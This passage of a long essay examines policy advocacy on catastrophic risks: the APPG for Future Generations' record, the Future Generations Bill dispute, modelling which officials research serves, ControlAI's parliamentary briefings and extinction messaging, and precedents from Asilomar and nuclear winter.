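They rated the impact of the review of risk assessment as high and put attribution at 85%, based on fairly good evidence. After they circulated a paper on risk management, Cabinet Office staff emailed to promise a review, the government announced one in March 2021, and the Deputy National Security Adviser wrote to thank Hilton for his contribution. But they put the counterfactual at only 67%. Before writing the paper, they would have given less than a 10% chance that the government would act without it. They raised this to about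 a third because their easy success suggested that officials might already have been planning a review.

A general difficulty with low-regret requests is that governments grant them most readily when they were about to do the same thing anyway. Brian and Hilton advised others to push for changes that governments will accept, but not for those that will happen regardless. People outside a ministry can find it hard to tell which is which.

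### What became of the three changes

In December 2025 Hilton, who posts as weeatquince, checked what had happened since (*APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, 2025). Few advocates do this, and his conclusions were less flattering than the original reports. The public risk register had become more detailed, relied less on misleading worst-case scenarios, and considered some risks over five years instead of two. It still left out supervolcanoes and AI, although AI appeared in the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025. The Cabinet Office had a new head of resilience without statutory powers. Scotland had consulted on a commissioner, but the responses were mixed and it had not created the post.

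Hilton lowered his scores accordingly:

| Change | Impact, 2021 | Impact, 2025 | Attribution, 2021 | Attribution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK risk assessment | High | Medium, with a question mark | 85% | 50% |
| Scottish commissioner | Medium | Low | 95% | 45% |

He now counted the Lords committee and the review of risk assessment as a single change. If the group did half the work behind that change and 45% of the work behind the Scottish plan, it spent £101,500 to achieve roughly one policy change. The cost per change is then about three times the original estimate, without counting what the group spent after June 2021 or adjusting for its staff's low pay. This is still cheap by the standards of public policy if somewhat better risk assessment makes a catastrophe noticeably less likely, but nobody has shown that it does.

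The attribution scores fell largely because other organisations, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had kept up the pressure. Hilton had feared that everything would fade without his group's continued work. The group proved fragile. Its only full-time employee had a family emergency in early 2024, and it lost its registration that March. It restarted in November 2025 but had still not published its inquiry into long-term policymaking, for which it had interviewed former ministers and heads of the civil service.

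Outside reviewers were favourable but added little evidence. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* recommended the group to donors for its early influence on policy. Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, once recommended it too, but based on Founders Pledge's evaluation, so the two endorsements amount to one. Brian and Hilton quote an unnamed reviewer who called the group very inexpensive and would have put it at the top of a list for expansion, but that is mainly a judgement about its costs. Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* admitted that the value of broad improvements to political institutions is very hard to establish.

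### The dispute over the Future Generations Bill

The group attracted more criticism for supporting the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, which was modelled on a 2015 Welsh law. Lord Bird, the group's co-chair and founder of the *Big Issue* magazine, led the campaign for it. The Bill would have required public bodies to meet present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". It sounds like a low-regret proposal, since almost everyone wants governments to think further ahead.

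Larks and Myers (2022), in *Concerns with the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, argued that the bill could leave future generations worse off. Read literally, the duty it creates might forbid a large benefit today because of a tiny harm later. Opponents of new railways or power lines could use the vague wording to block them. They said an earlier law in Wales had led the government to cancel a road whose projected benefits were 2.2 times its costs. Extra paperwork could also slow the response to a new catastrophe, as purchasing rules had done during COVID.

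Hilton replied that the draft was a campaign tool and would never become law, because private members' bills from the Lords almost never do. He would have removed the courts' role, and he agreed that the five oversight mechanisms could give too many people a veto. He still thought the Bill would do more good than harm, because its core would require the government to set long-term goals and track progress towards them, and nobody knew a better remedy for short-term politics. Myers agreed that this draft had almost no chance of passing but worried that later bills might follow it. He wanted to try the idea first in a few sectors, or with a random selection of mayors.

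The Bill fails the test as drafted. The open question was how officials, judges and objectors would use a vague duty, and this had little to do with which catastrophe is most likely. Advocates who list only grand strategic questions will miss ordinary problems like this one. Myers's trial would probably pass, since a government could end it if it went badly. Hilton himself called the lack of a review date a genuine fault.

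Both sides agreed on the Chief Risk Officer and the layers of accountability under that post, which Larks and Myers called a good starting point. Agreement between a proposal's author and his critics is better evidence that the proposal is safe than the author's belief alone.

### Narrow advocacy as preparation

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works mostly with international civil servants, defends such work on different grounds. Its staff described narrowly targeted advocacy as a way to build capacity. An organisation that makes a small request learns who its allies are, tests its message at little risk, and gains introductions to networks it could not have entered alone. In its early work, the institute kept its message general, saying that governments neglect catastrophic threats and the long-term future. Its specific advice was about how officials make decisions, which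 left it free to choose particular policies later.

This differs from Flynn's advice to gain skills and jobs first and leave advocacy for later, because here the advocacy produces the contacts. The institute's reasoning is plausible, and its work has had at least one visible product. It funded the literature review and survey behind *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), a report by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction on what drives global and existential catastrophes. Two years later Sundaram and Mani wrote their introduction to the subject for the same office. The office may have wanted that introduction anyway, and neither publication is evidence that any government changed its plans.

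A claim to be building capacity is also hard to disprove, because an organisation can make it for years without ever using the capacity. Hilton complained in his retrospective that policy groups often report meetings and newspaper mentions as if they were results. A group that takes the Simon Institute's approach could avoid this by stating in advance what it expects its contacts to make possible, and by when.

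### Small gains and limited attention

Generic requests may do very little about the largest risks, as Hilton conceded in 2022. He guessed that AI was about three times as likely to cause a catastrophe as biological and unknown risks, but that policy work could address those other risks about six times as easily. By these guesses, an hour spent on the other risks would do about twice as much good, so modest policy work can be worth doing even for someone who thinks AI is the greatest danger. By 2025 he leaned further towards specific policies, and thought his group might have achieved more by working on particular risks.

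There is also the matter of attention. A minister's adviser who has spent half an hour on the format of the risk register may not have another half hour for pathogen screening. In decision theory, "regret" means the difference between what a choice yields and what the best available choice would have yielded. By that measure a safe proposal can have high regret. Suppose an open question has two plausible answers, and advocates can get a hearing for only one of three proposals:

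| Proposal | Value under answer A | Value under answer B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| General improvement | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Specific measure | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Drastic law | 100 | −100 | 110 |

The general improvement does some good under either answer. But if A is true, advocates who chose it gave up 90 units of good that the drastic law would have done. The specific measure has the smallest possible regret, though it achieves nothing under B. These numbers are invented, and the problem disappears if advocates can ask for both the general improvement and the specific measure. The problem also matters less when a field is young and nobody has yet found a specific measure worth asking for. As the research improves, generic requests become a worse use of a meeting.

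### Agreement that hides disagreement

People can also agree on a recommendation only because it is vague. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes two prerequisites for benefiting from AI: conditions in which humans keep meaningful agency alongside it, and a global security architecture stable enough to allow those conditions. Few people would object to either, but an official who supports chip export controls and one who thinks they make conflict more likely can both endorse a stable security architecture, and they will disagree once somebody drafts a policy.

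One reply is to write the proposal in enough detail for an official to carry it out, then show it to people with opposing views on the open questions. The Asterisk article is a step in this direction, because its authors had publicly disagreed about AI for months. Even there, the two groups may have different reasons for wanting a government that tracks the industry well, and may disagree about what it should do with the information.

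How much time governments have to prepare is also an open question. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to prepare for a range of AI futures with measures such as independent testing of AI systems and better monitoring of progress. But they acknowledge that many of these investments would not mature soon enough to be useful on the shortest credible timelines. A recruitment scheme that needs five years to produce experienced officials is nearly useless if the decisive choices come within two years. It still counts as low-regret under the definition because it does little harm. Advocates could therefore fill a government's agenda with such schemes while the time for stronger measures ran out.

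Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on events that would force a change of plan. Their examples are AI systems that complete several-week software projects without help, or that automate more than half of AI research. Advocates could use the same events to decide when to stop asking for better risk registers and start asking for measures that directly limit the danger.

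## Knowing which policymakers the research is for

A proposal can be safe, well researched and well timed, and still go to somebody with no power to adopt it. Habryka's doubts about GCRI in 2019 were partly about its audience. A policy paper does good only through what its readers do. Its value is roughly the chance that it reaches a given reader in time, multiplied by the chance that it then changes the reader's decision and by the good the change does.

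Suppose a paper has a 50% chance of reaching an official in time and then a 10% chance of changing a decision, and the change would do 100 units of good. On average, the paper does 5 units of good. Another year of research might improve the recommendation so that the change would do 120 units, which raises the average to 6. Finding an official who is twice as likely to act on the original paper raises it to 10. These numbers are invented, and for some papers more research would do more good than finding a better reader, but a researcher who knows nothing about the readers can't tell whether that is true of her paper.

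An audience model is a set of explicit claims about the people a researcher wants to inform. Most researchers have a vague one in their heads, and writing it down lets other people correct it.

### One paper and its readers

Habryka had the impression that GCRI wrote mainly for policymakers rather than for effective altruists or specialists in GCR. Baum replied that it wrote for all of them, as well as for scholars in neighbouring fields and companies working on AI. *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* had a policy framing, partly to suit its sponsor, and Baum also considered policymakers the most important audience for work on nuclear weapons. But GCRI also used the paper to address how much priority nuclear war deserves compared with other problems, a question that probably interests donors more than defence officials.

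Although Habryka was not a policymaker, he valued this paper most because it improved his understanding of the world and he expected to keep using it as a reference. Another participant in the discussion had consulted a GCRI paper while researching nuclear war, and wished it had examined whatever data existed instead of giving a high-level summary. Baum explained that GCRI had written its two recent papers on nuclear war for a wide audience, including people unfamiliar with risk analysis.

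A paper like this can't easily satisfy every reader. A researcher wants every near-miss with its source, the formula that combines them and the assumptions behind it, so that she can find mistakes and reuse the sound parts. An official in charge of early-warning systems needs little of that. He wants to know which incidents his systems could have prevented, what a fix would cost and how much it would reduce the risk. A donor wants a comparison with pandemics and AI.

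Uncertainty is harder to handle than length, since an author can add a summary to a long paper. To a researcher, a very wide range for the probability of war is a good result, but a busy official may take it to mean that nobody knows and turn to something else. The official also wants a recommendation, but a researcher who dislikes the recommendation may start to distrust the analysis.

One analysis can support several texts, though. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, describes how researchers at CSER approached talks on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. They held a workshop with the people involved, then drafted different versions of the report for different readers.

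Baum said GCRI could have explained who its audience was in its application if it had known this would matter to the fund. One page would probably have been enough.

### Six questions about a reader

To have a usable model of their audience, researchers need to know who makes the decision, what that person can legally do, what they already believe, what they need and by when, whom they trust, and what they would do differently after reading the research.

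Researchers easily overlook what a policymaker has the legal power to do. Members of the Scottish Parliament can debate whether AI threatens national security, but only Westminster can legislate on national security. Deadlines matter just as much, because a committee will not reopen a published report to include better research.

The hardest question is what a reader would do differently, and asking it helps identify papers that would change nothing. If the only answer is that the reader would be better informed, the researcher has probably picked the wrong reader or has not worked out what to ask for. Rios Rojas and colleagues would object that a conversation can be worthwhile even if it only raises awareness, because it builds skills and contacts. That is a fair reason to have the conversation, though a poor one for spending a year on the paper.

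### An MP's aide and the author of a risk register

Suppose researchers estimate that each year there is a 1 in 600 chance of a volcanic eruption large enough to ruin harvests on several continents. (This number is invented too.) When Hilton checked in December 2025, the UK's public risk register still left out supervolcanoes. Both an MP's aide and a civil servant who drafts the register might therefore have a use for the research. A first attempt at modelling them could look like this:

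| | MP's aide | Civil servant drafting the register |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The MP, though the aide chooses much of what the MP reads | Senior officials and ministers, working from the civil servant's draft |
| What they may do | The MP can question ministers, speak in debates and propose amendments | Propose a new entry or rewrite an old one, but not spend money or change the law |
| What they believe | Has probably never thought about it and may suspect a fringe cause | Knows the risk exists but may think it too unlikely to include |
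| What they need, and when | One page and a question to ask, before next week's debate | Likelihood and impact in the register's own format, with sources, before work on the next edition closes |
| Whom they trust | Colleagues in the party, constituents, well-known institutions | Government scientists, other departments, published research |
| What they would do differently | Have the MP ask why the register omits the risk | Add an entry, or record a reason for leaving it out |

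These are guesses that need checking, and someone who used to work on the register could probably correct the right-hand column in an hour. Rios Rojas and colleagues strongly recommend testing recommendations on former civil servants or government advisers.

The researchers' paper might give the risk per century, 1 − (599/600)^100, or about 15%. The register now looks five years ahead for some risks, so its author may need the five-year risk, 1 − (599/600)^5, which is about 0.8%, or 1 in 120. She also needs the range around that figure and the reasoning behind it, because another department may challenge the entry. Rios Rojas and colleagues warn researchers to say plainly when a number is an estimate, in case officials mistake it for the result of a quantitative analysis.

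The aide could use the same 1 in 120 figure, since a parliament lasts up to five years, but would probably find a sentence about food prices in the constituency more useful. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez says that British parliamentarians often have only two to five staff, who have to cover everything from local problems to every bill before Parliament. She briefs them for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Nobody in an office that small would read a forty-page technical report. But the one-page version would be nearly useless to the person who writes the register, because it would leave out what she needs to defend the entry.

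Rios Rojas and colleagues suggest building relationships with political advisers for short-term advocacy and with civil servants for the long term. They advise researchers to show politicians and their advisers that a recommendation will not lose them votes, and to explain how it would affect their legacy. A civil servant has no votes to lose and will probably care more about whether the entry will survive scrutiny.

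### What officials already believe

Few studies have asked policymakers about catastrophic risk directly. The most useful, *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021), reports interviews with 16 people in late 2019 and 2020. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission. Others worked on policy in civil society or private companies. All dealt with AI or biotechnology, though not all worked on catastrophes. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were handling them and what stood in the way. Nathan and Hyams coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

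Interviewees widely considered existing arrangements inadequate. Several thought governments would act only after a disaster, and in late 2019 one adviser predicted that this would happen with pandemics. If such views are common, many officials don't need a briefing to convince them that governments are unprepared. Nathan and Hyams compare this with climate change, where senior people accept the science but still do not act decisively.

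Some of the reasons interviewees gave for inaction were about power, such as competition between states and governments' duty to put their own citizens first. Others were more ordinary. One interviewee said that lawmakers have as little room for long-term thinking as a single parent with three jobs. Research can help with the ordinary problems, for instance by giving an overworked official a finished paragraph, but it will do much less about rivalry between great powers.

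Another interviewee persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress, who neither understood the subject nor cared about it. The interviewee and the aide changed a few words in a directive, which led to a significant amount of money going to research on ethics. A list of intended readers that included only the person with formal power would have left out the aide.

The interviewees also said little about new institutions, such as commissioners for future generations, which the GCR literature often recommends and Hilton's parliamentary group had promoted in Scotland. They were more hopeful about codes of conduct, funders and researchers' incentives. They may have judged sensibly what is feasible, or officials may prefer reforms outside their own institutions.

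Nathan and Hyams acknowledge that their sixteen interviewees cannot represent policymakers in general. They started with trusted contacts and relevant organisations, then asked interviewees for further names. This got them some very senior people but probably favoured those already interested in the subject. Officials who have never thought about catastrophic risk may be much less sceptical of existing arrangements.

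Policymakers' beliefs also change, so an audience model needs a date. A British research official drew on COVID in an answer about future threats, and confirmed that the answer would have been different a year earlier. Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases*, report a faster change. A specialist who had struggled to get appointments with senior congressional staff to discuss bioterrorism began hearing from members of Congress on 12 September 2001.

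### Labels, money and something to do

In 2017, Schoch-Spana and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries to learn how to win support for work on global catastrophic biological risks, or biological events that could damage humanity as a whole. The experts' fields ranged from the life sciences to the history of plagues. Most were academics, so their advice about policymakers is mostly second-hand.

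The experts did not agree on what the term covered. Most thought first of natural pandemics such as the 1918 influenza, while those who followed biotechnology worried more about engineered pathogens. Many disliked the label because they found it clumsy, alarming and hard to translate, and some thought people in poorer countries would see it as a rich-world preoccupation that ignored the diseases already killing their children. Schoch-Spana and colleagues recommend saying "pandemic" instead.

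Nathan and Hyams's interviewees disagreed about the broader label, global catastrophic risk (GCR). One thought that talk of GCR frightened senior leaders and preferred "tail end risk mitigation", which is closer to what risk managers already say. Another hoped that within three to five years he could tell a four-star general he worked on existential risk without sounding like a survivalist. Nathan and Hyams suggest that familiar terms work better inside government and that dramatic ones may help raise public awareness. That is plausible, but they didn't interview any members of the public.

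Terminology also causes confusion between departments. A health security specialist told Nathan and Hyams that "preparedness" has no standard definition for a budget official. A health ministry that requests money for preparedness will face pointed questions about what it is buying and what the return is. The experts in the Johns Hopkins study likewise advised talking to finance ministers about jobs and growth, and to security officials about instability. Each audience needs a different paper, so a researcher with time to write only one needs to know which ministry controls the money.

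Both the experts and the campaigners whom Schoch-Spana and colleagues interviewed insisted on offering a solution. Many experts also recommended pointing out everyday benefits, since a laboratory network that detects cholera would also help in a pandemic. A few disagreed, including one who compared ordinary outbreaks to a rainy day in Florida and the worst ones to a major hurricane. That expert feared that governments would never fund preparations for the worst outbreaks if advocates made them sound routine. This is a drawback of tailoring a message, because emphasizing familiar problems may attract money only for those problems.

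In April and May 2018, for the historical part of the study, the team interviewed 20 people who had helped bring nuclear winter (seven people), bioterrorism (seven) or climate change (six) to public attention. Audiences reacted differently to the same facts. When scientists told the UN General Assembly in 1989 that a nuclear war could darken and cool the whole planet, delegates from countries outside the conflict were shaken, because they had assumed the superpowers endangered mainly themselves. But an informant from the medical and humanitarian community thought the public reacted more strongly to images of burning cities and found a planetary winter too abstract.

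The bioterrorism specialists learned to give politicians a short list of points tied to their districts. They also used props, such as the bottle of harmless white powder that one specialist carried into meetings to show how easily anthrax would pass through security. Another called their method "hurt 'em and heal 'em" because they first frightened the audience and then told it what to do.

These are prominent campaigners' recollections, some given more than thirty years after the events, of dangers that did reach the public agenda. Nobody interviewed people who had used the same techniques and failed. One informant thought the 2001 anthrax letters had raised awareness more than his own efforts had.

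The report by Rios Rojas and colleagues has a similar weakness. They surveyed nine CSER researchers, interviewed six, and held a two-hour discussion with 26. They also spoke to one policymaker and one go-between for academics and government, for half an hour each. The six cases are all successes: evidence for a House of Lords inquiry on AI, a bill, the parliamentary group for future generations, advice to the Cabinet Office, help for international organisations with forecasting, and the workshop on biological weapons. The report therefore describes what CSER's staff believe worked for them, with almost no evidence from policymakers.

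Some of its advice is still easy to accept because it is common sense. Researchers should read up on a politician's interests before a meeting, prepare for likely questions, and, if they want a government to spend more on one thing, suggest where it could spend less. Rios Rojas and colleagues also tell academics that they don't need to master the whole policy process, because officials want their expertise and usually handle the procedure themselves. Researchers can therefore manage with little knowledge of procedure, as long as they know who the official is and when the decision will be made.

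### ControlAI's briefings

The largest recent body of experience comes from a campaign by ControlAI, which had no contacts in Parliament when it started. García Martínez held 140 first briefings with British parliamentarians or their staff between September 2024 and February 2026, only 14 of them with staff alone. About 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The campaign asked lawmakers to support a public statement that cites Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads on the risk of extinction from AI and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

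The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. Support then grew steadily with the number of briefings until there were 40 or 50 supporters, when they began introducing their colleagues and growth sped up. García Martínez had expected the parties to differ, but personal factors mattered more, such as training in computer science, an interest in environmental problems or a child who works in technology. One parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what he could do about the problem. She now tells lawmakers early in each meeting what their next step could be, a lesson the bioterrorism specialists also drew.

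By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a forum post that compares the campaign with others in Britain. Most came from more than 160 meetings, one with the Prime Minister's office. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list had also sent over 10,000 emails to politicians and journalists, but the post attributes only about five to ten signatures to these emails.

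ControlAI has since moved from collecting signatures to promoting legislation, and has expanded its work to other countries. It drafted an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, though such private members' bills very rarely become law (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). In July 2026, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reported that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the effort with ControlAI to have AI formally recognised as such a threat. By March, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, according to Andrea (2026) in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* also says its work prompted two debates in the House of Lords and a series of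 hearings in the Canadian Parliament.

This is a lot of access for a small organisation. But 32 of the 125 signatories sit in legislatures without power over national security, and most of the other 93 can put pressure on ministers but don't make the decisions themselves. ControlAI knows this, and says it first wanted to make the danger common knowledge among politicians. Judged by the six questions, it has good evidence about what lawmakers will believe and sign, but much less about what ministers and civil servants would do differently.

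### Whether to open with extinction

When García Martínez's team first showed its statement to some staff and MPs, they all said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians then signed it. She thinks campaigners lose politicians' trust if they change the message to suit each one, because politicians talk to each other and will notice.

Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has been talking to elected officials in the United States since 2023. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he recalls dinners where people who worried about AI brought up terrorists using chatbots, and a sitting official replied that he was far more afraid of AI that improves itself and wipes out humanity. Soares thinks that hiding one's real concern is dishonest and usually obvious, and that measures against bioterrorism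 would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. He admits that he has no expertise in politics, and the officials invited to such dinners are not a random sample.

The best evidence against leading with extinction comes from the general public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 American adults in October 2025. Respondents saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The purpose was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs and children did best. Extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

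This method measures only relative appeal. Some message has to come last even if all of them work, and picking a sentence in a survey is not the same as writing to a politician. A British experiment by the Social Change Lab, a research organisation, came closer to real behaviour. It randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index where the most effective topic, environmental harm, scored 100, extinction scored 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. But in experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about extinction made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms.

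Some campaigners also say that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. They attribute the figures to the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work. The foundation surveyed roughly 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, but not two years earlier, so the 67% must come from somewhere else, perhaps from a different question put to different people. Trippenbach and colleagues, however, cite the same survey, along with another poll, as evidence that this concern has held steady at around 60%. The supposed fall is therefore not a sound reason to avoid the subject.

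Public attention to AI in general may even have risen. Trippenbach and colleagues reported that people in the 2025 survey ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and several other problems. In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported on a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The countries and questions differ, so the size of any change is uncertain.

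None of these polls measures what officials think. Politicians care about public opinion because voters hold it, but they may personally be more or less worried than the voters are. The evidence about officials consists of the divided interviews Nathan and Hyams collected, the Johns Hopkins experts' fear that listeners would roll their eyes, and the experience of people like García Martínez and Soares.

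The signatures ControlAI collected disprove the prediction that no politician would sign a statement containing the word, but they don't show that it is the best way to begin. The lawmakers had agreed to a meeting, so they were probably more open than average, and nobody offered half of them a milder statement for comparison. They could also ask questions, whereas survey respondents saw one sentence. The statement also attributes the warning to famous scientists and ends with a request, so the lawmakers had more to persuade them than the frightening word.

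ControlAI could test this without hiding anything by telling every lawmaker the same things and choosing at random whether to raise extinction at the start of the meeting or halfway through. The test would take many meetings, because with 50 lawmakers in each group and about 70% signing, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 18 percentage points.

Until somebody runs such a test, the choice should depend on the audience. Extinction is a reasonable opening for a lawmaker who has agreed to half an hour on AI, but probably a poor one for a mass petition. The author of a risk register mainly needs a likelihood, an impact and a source, and should include extinction if the evidence supports it as an outcome. An advocate who starts with jobs doesn't mislead an official if she says plainly, when it becomes relevant, that she fears something worse, but she does if she hopes the official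 never finds out.

### Building a model without outreach

Researchers who want to delay outreach can still learn a lot about their audience. Statutes set out an official's powers, parliamentary records show what politicians have said, and calls for evidence come with deadlines. Rios Rojas and colleagues give the example of a specialist who knows that Biological Weapons Convention members meet every December, and so plans to offer advice around July. Former officials can describe how an office works, and published interviews like those by Nathan and Hyams show the range of attitudes to expect.

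Interviewing serving officials is a borderline case of outreach. It is direct contact, but a researcher who only wants to learn is not trying to inform or influence anyone. Rios Rojas and colleagues suggest asking policymakers, before the research begins, what they would need to understand a subject better. The answer may save the researcher a year's work on the wrong question, and the researcher can ask without recommending anything.

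People are not very good at predicting what they would do differently after reading, so this is much harder to learn by asking them. The staff and MPs who told ControlAI that nobody would sign were wrong, even though they were describing their own workplace. García Martínez compares briefing lawmakers to tennis, which nobody learns from books. She concludes that campaigners should ask how many people a piece of feedback comes from, and should demand much more evidence before giving up a message they care deeply about. This worked for her, but it is a risky general rule, because anyone attached to a message can always decide that the sample is too small.

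It would be safer to write down in advance what result would count against the message, such as fewer than five signatures after 30 meetings. A researcher who isn't campaigning can run a smaller test by sending the author of the risk register a draft entry on volcanic eruptions, asking what is missing, and checking whether any of the draft appears in the next edition.

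## What happened when scientists warned governments early

Evidence about the effects of public warnings has to come from history, because those effects take much longer to appear than the effects of sending an official a draft. A researcher can usually find out within a year or two whether the official used any of the draft. Four of the better-known cases of public warnings outside AI are recombinant DNA in the 1970s, nuclear winter in the 1980s, molecular nanotechnology from 1986 and mirror life in 2024. They differ in how settled the science was, what the scientists asked for and from whom, and what followed. In each case, what would have happened without the warning is the hardest thing to establish.

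### Recombinant DNA

Baum argued in 2019 that safety rules depend on scientists accepting them, using recombinant DNA as his example. He cited *The Asilomar Conference* by Katja Grace (2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of whether the episode was a useful precedent for work on AI safety.

In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. They planned to put the new DNA into the bacterium next, but another scientist, Bob Pollack, objected, and Berg dropped the experiment after talking to colleagues. In 1973 Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that could combine DNA from any two organisms. The scientists who heard him were excited and then worried, and they voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to arrange a study of the risks. The Academy set up a committee chaired by Berg.

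In July 1974 the committee asked scientists to suspend three types of experiment until a conference could assess them. Everyone complied, including those who disagreed. The conference, held seven months later at Asilomar, California, ended the suspension and recommended guidelines, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments and a short list of experiments that nobody should do yet. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, made the guidelines a condition of its grants. Companies also followed them voluntarily.

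Nobody had a good way to estimate the danger, so people argued from natural selection or from imagined scenarios, often outside their own specialities. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the call for a pause but soon changed his mind and voted against the conference statement. Berg's committee could still call for the pause without knowing how large the danger was, because it asked only for time to find out, which meant delaying promising work by a few months.

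The research turned out to be fairly safe. As evidence accumulated, the NIH relaxed the guidelines, and by 2015 they imposed few constraints. Grace points out that the alarm may still have been reasonable, since a small chance of catastrophe can justify precautions. If it was a mistake, it did fairly little harm because the NIH could easily loosen its guidelines, whereas Congress might have taken far longer to repeal a law.

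It is less clear that the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Grace imagines that dangerous organisms escaped from a laboratory about once a month and that the precautions halved the rate. This would halve the harm from an organism that caused a brief stomach ache, but if the first escape ended civilisation, it would only postpone the end by about a month. Scientists also bred a weakened *E. coli* that was meant to be unable to survive outside the laboratory, but it proved hardier than they had believed.

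Grace doubts that the scientists would have given up much research that looked only fairly dangerous. Most wanted to get on with their work, and a sizeable minority thought that science should never face constraints. Many also believed their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Pollack said he would probably have talked himself out of his worries if his own work had been at stake. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists will accept a short pause and tolerable rules, but weak evidence of whether they would abandon a field.

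Without the warning, the same research would probably have gone ahead in sloppier laboratories, but without a catastrophe. Berg and the geneticist George Church regard better laboratory safety as one of the main benefits of Asilomar, because many researchers were entering from other fields with no training in handling microbes. Congress might instead have passed a federal law, since it took an interest in banning the research. Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned the research for a time before setting up a review board of mostly non-scientists. Many participants at Asilomar wanted to regulate themselves before outsiders did. On the last night, a law professor's talk about who might be liable if somebody got hurt frightened them into producing recommendations the next day. Berg thinks the prospect of making money from the technology ended the talk of a ban.

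The conference also had lasting effects beyond what its participants voted for. The organisers kept military uses and human genetic engineering off the agenda. Berg and his co-organiser David Baltimore credit the meeting's success to this, while the historian Sheldon Krimsky criticises them for it. Baltimore also thinks that worry about engineered weapons drew attention away from natural pathogens, which remain more promising as weapons. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by an organiser of a later meeting on biotechnology, traces another problem to 1975, when scientists came to equate safety with keeping engineered organisms inside the laboratory. That idea is little help with genetically modified crops or with bacteria meant to clean up polluted soil. It has lasted for decades, although the NIH was able to loosen the guidelines based on it within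 years.

The scientists at Asilomar acted before the evidence was clear, but not long before the supposed danger, since the risky experiments were already in their labs. Baltimore recalls that they spent little time on anything more than five years away, and Grace found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technology many years ahead. The case therefore supports asking for precautions before the science is clear, but it is much weaker support for approaching governments about a danger still decades off.

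### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a paper in *Science* arguing that a nuclear war could chill the whole planet. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) explains that soot from burning cities absorbs sunlight high in the atmosphere. This warms the surrounding air, which keeps the soot aloft for years while the ground below turns dark and cold. The early models predicted twilight at noon and freezing temperatures in summer.

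Sagan took the result to the public without waiting for other groups to check it. He described it in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, weeks before the scientific paper came out, and discussed its policy implications in *Foreign Affairs* that winter. He argued that a first strike would make no sense, because a country could suffer almost no retaliation and still be ruined by the smoke from its enemy's cities. He wanted the superpowers to cut their arsenals to a level that could not set off such a catastrophe. This required two hostile governments to rebuild their defence policy, a much larger request than Berg's, which was for colleagues to delay some experiments for a few months.

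Sagan's best-known opponent was the physicist Edward Teller of Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons. Teller called him a "propagandizer". He did not deny that a war might cool the climate, but said nobody could know by how much. Larger studies in the 1980s, funded by American and international agencies, found less extreme freezing than the first models but supported the general conclusion. Ross stresses that Teller's laboratory stood to gain from the Reagan administration's arms build-up. That is a reason to check its arguments carefully, but they may still be right, and Ross accepts that large uncertainties remain.

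Congress ordered a new review in its defence act for 2021, and the National Academies published it in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee followed the chain of events from the choice of targets through fires, smoke and climate to crops and societies, and found that uncertainty grows with every step. According to Ross, published studies largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagree about how much would get there. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot that rises above the weather can stay for years. How high the smoke rises depends on how a modern city would burn. The great city fires of the past may be a poor guide, because building materials, layouts and fire safety have changed.

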